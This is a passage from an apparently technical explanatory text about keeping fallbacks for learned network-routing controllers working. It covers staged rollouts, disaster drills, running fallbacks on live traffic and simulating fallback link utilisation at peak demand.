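The killswitch had a fault and SWAN's link weights were incorrect, but both problems stayed hidden until someone needed the mechanism. A fallback for a learned controller runs the same risk, and the risk grows as the model improves because the fallback takes over less often.

Operators run tests to find such faults early. Before Microsoft moved to BlastShield, its engineers spent many months testing the new routing in a virtual copy of the production network, where they deliberately introduced faults. Microsoft now releases new software to two staging sites first, then to the slice where a failure would do the least harm, and later to larger slices. After its 2019 outage, Google promised to include similar catastrophic failures in its regular disaster tests.

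Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a 2026 account of its work after the two outages, describes a drill on April 7 of that year in which more than 200 staff practiced using emergency access to internal systems. Cloudflare had added backup access to 18 important services because its engineers normally reach them through Cloudflare's own products. When a new file is unreadable, the proxies now keep the last good version, or pass traffic without a bot score if none is available. These changes address the known failures, but a drill can't show how the system will behave in a failure nobody has thought of.

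For routing, the surest way to test the fallback is to let it carry real traffic regularly. The network loses the model's better routes during each test, but in the example network with C silent, using the fallback for one hour a week would raise the average MLU only from 0.6 to about 0.602. The operator could limit the risk further by testing one slice at a time.

Using the fallback constantly doesn't have to waste the model either, if the fallback carries only part of the traffic. CFR-RL's model picks only a tenth of the demands to reroute and leaves the rest on default routes, but in simulations on Abilene CFR-RL still clearly outperformed the default routes alone.

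Rehearsing the fallback in a quiet hour doesn't show whether it could carry peak traffic, and a full rehearsal at a peak could cause the outage it is meant to prevent. To cover peak times, a program can apply the routers' actual shortest-path routes to the current demand matrix at each update and compute the MLU that would result, much as Microsoft's simulator does. If A's traffic had grown to 12 units, the program would warn of an overload while the model's routes still kept the real network within capacity. Before the network had to fall back, the operator could add capacity, choose a better fallback or decide which traffic to drop first.
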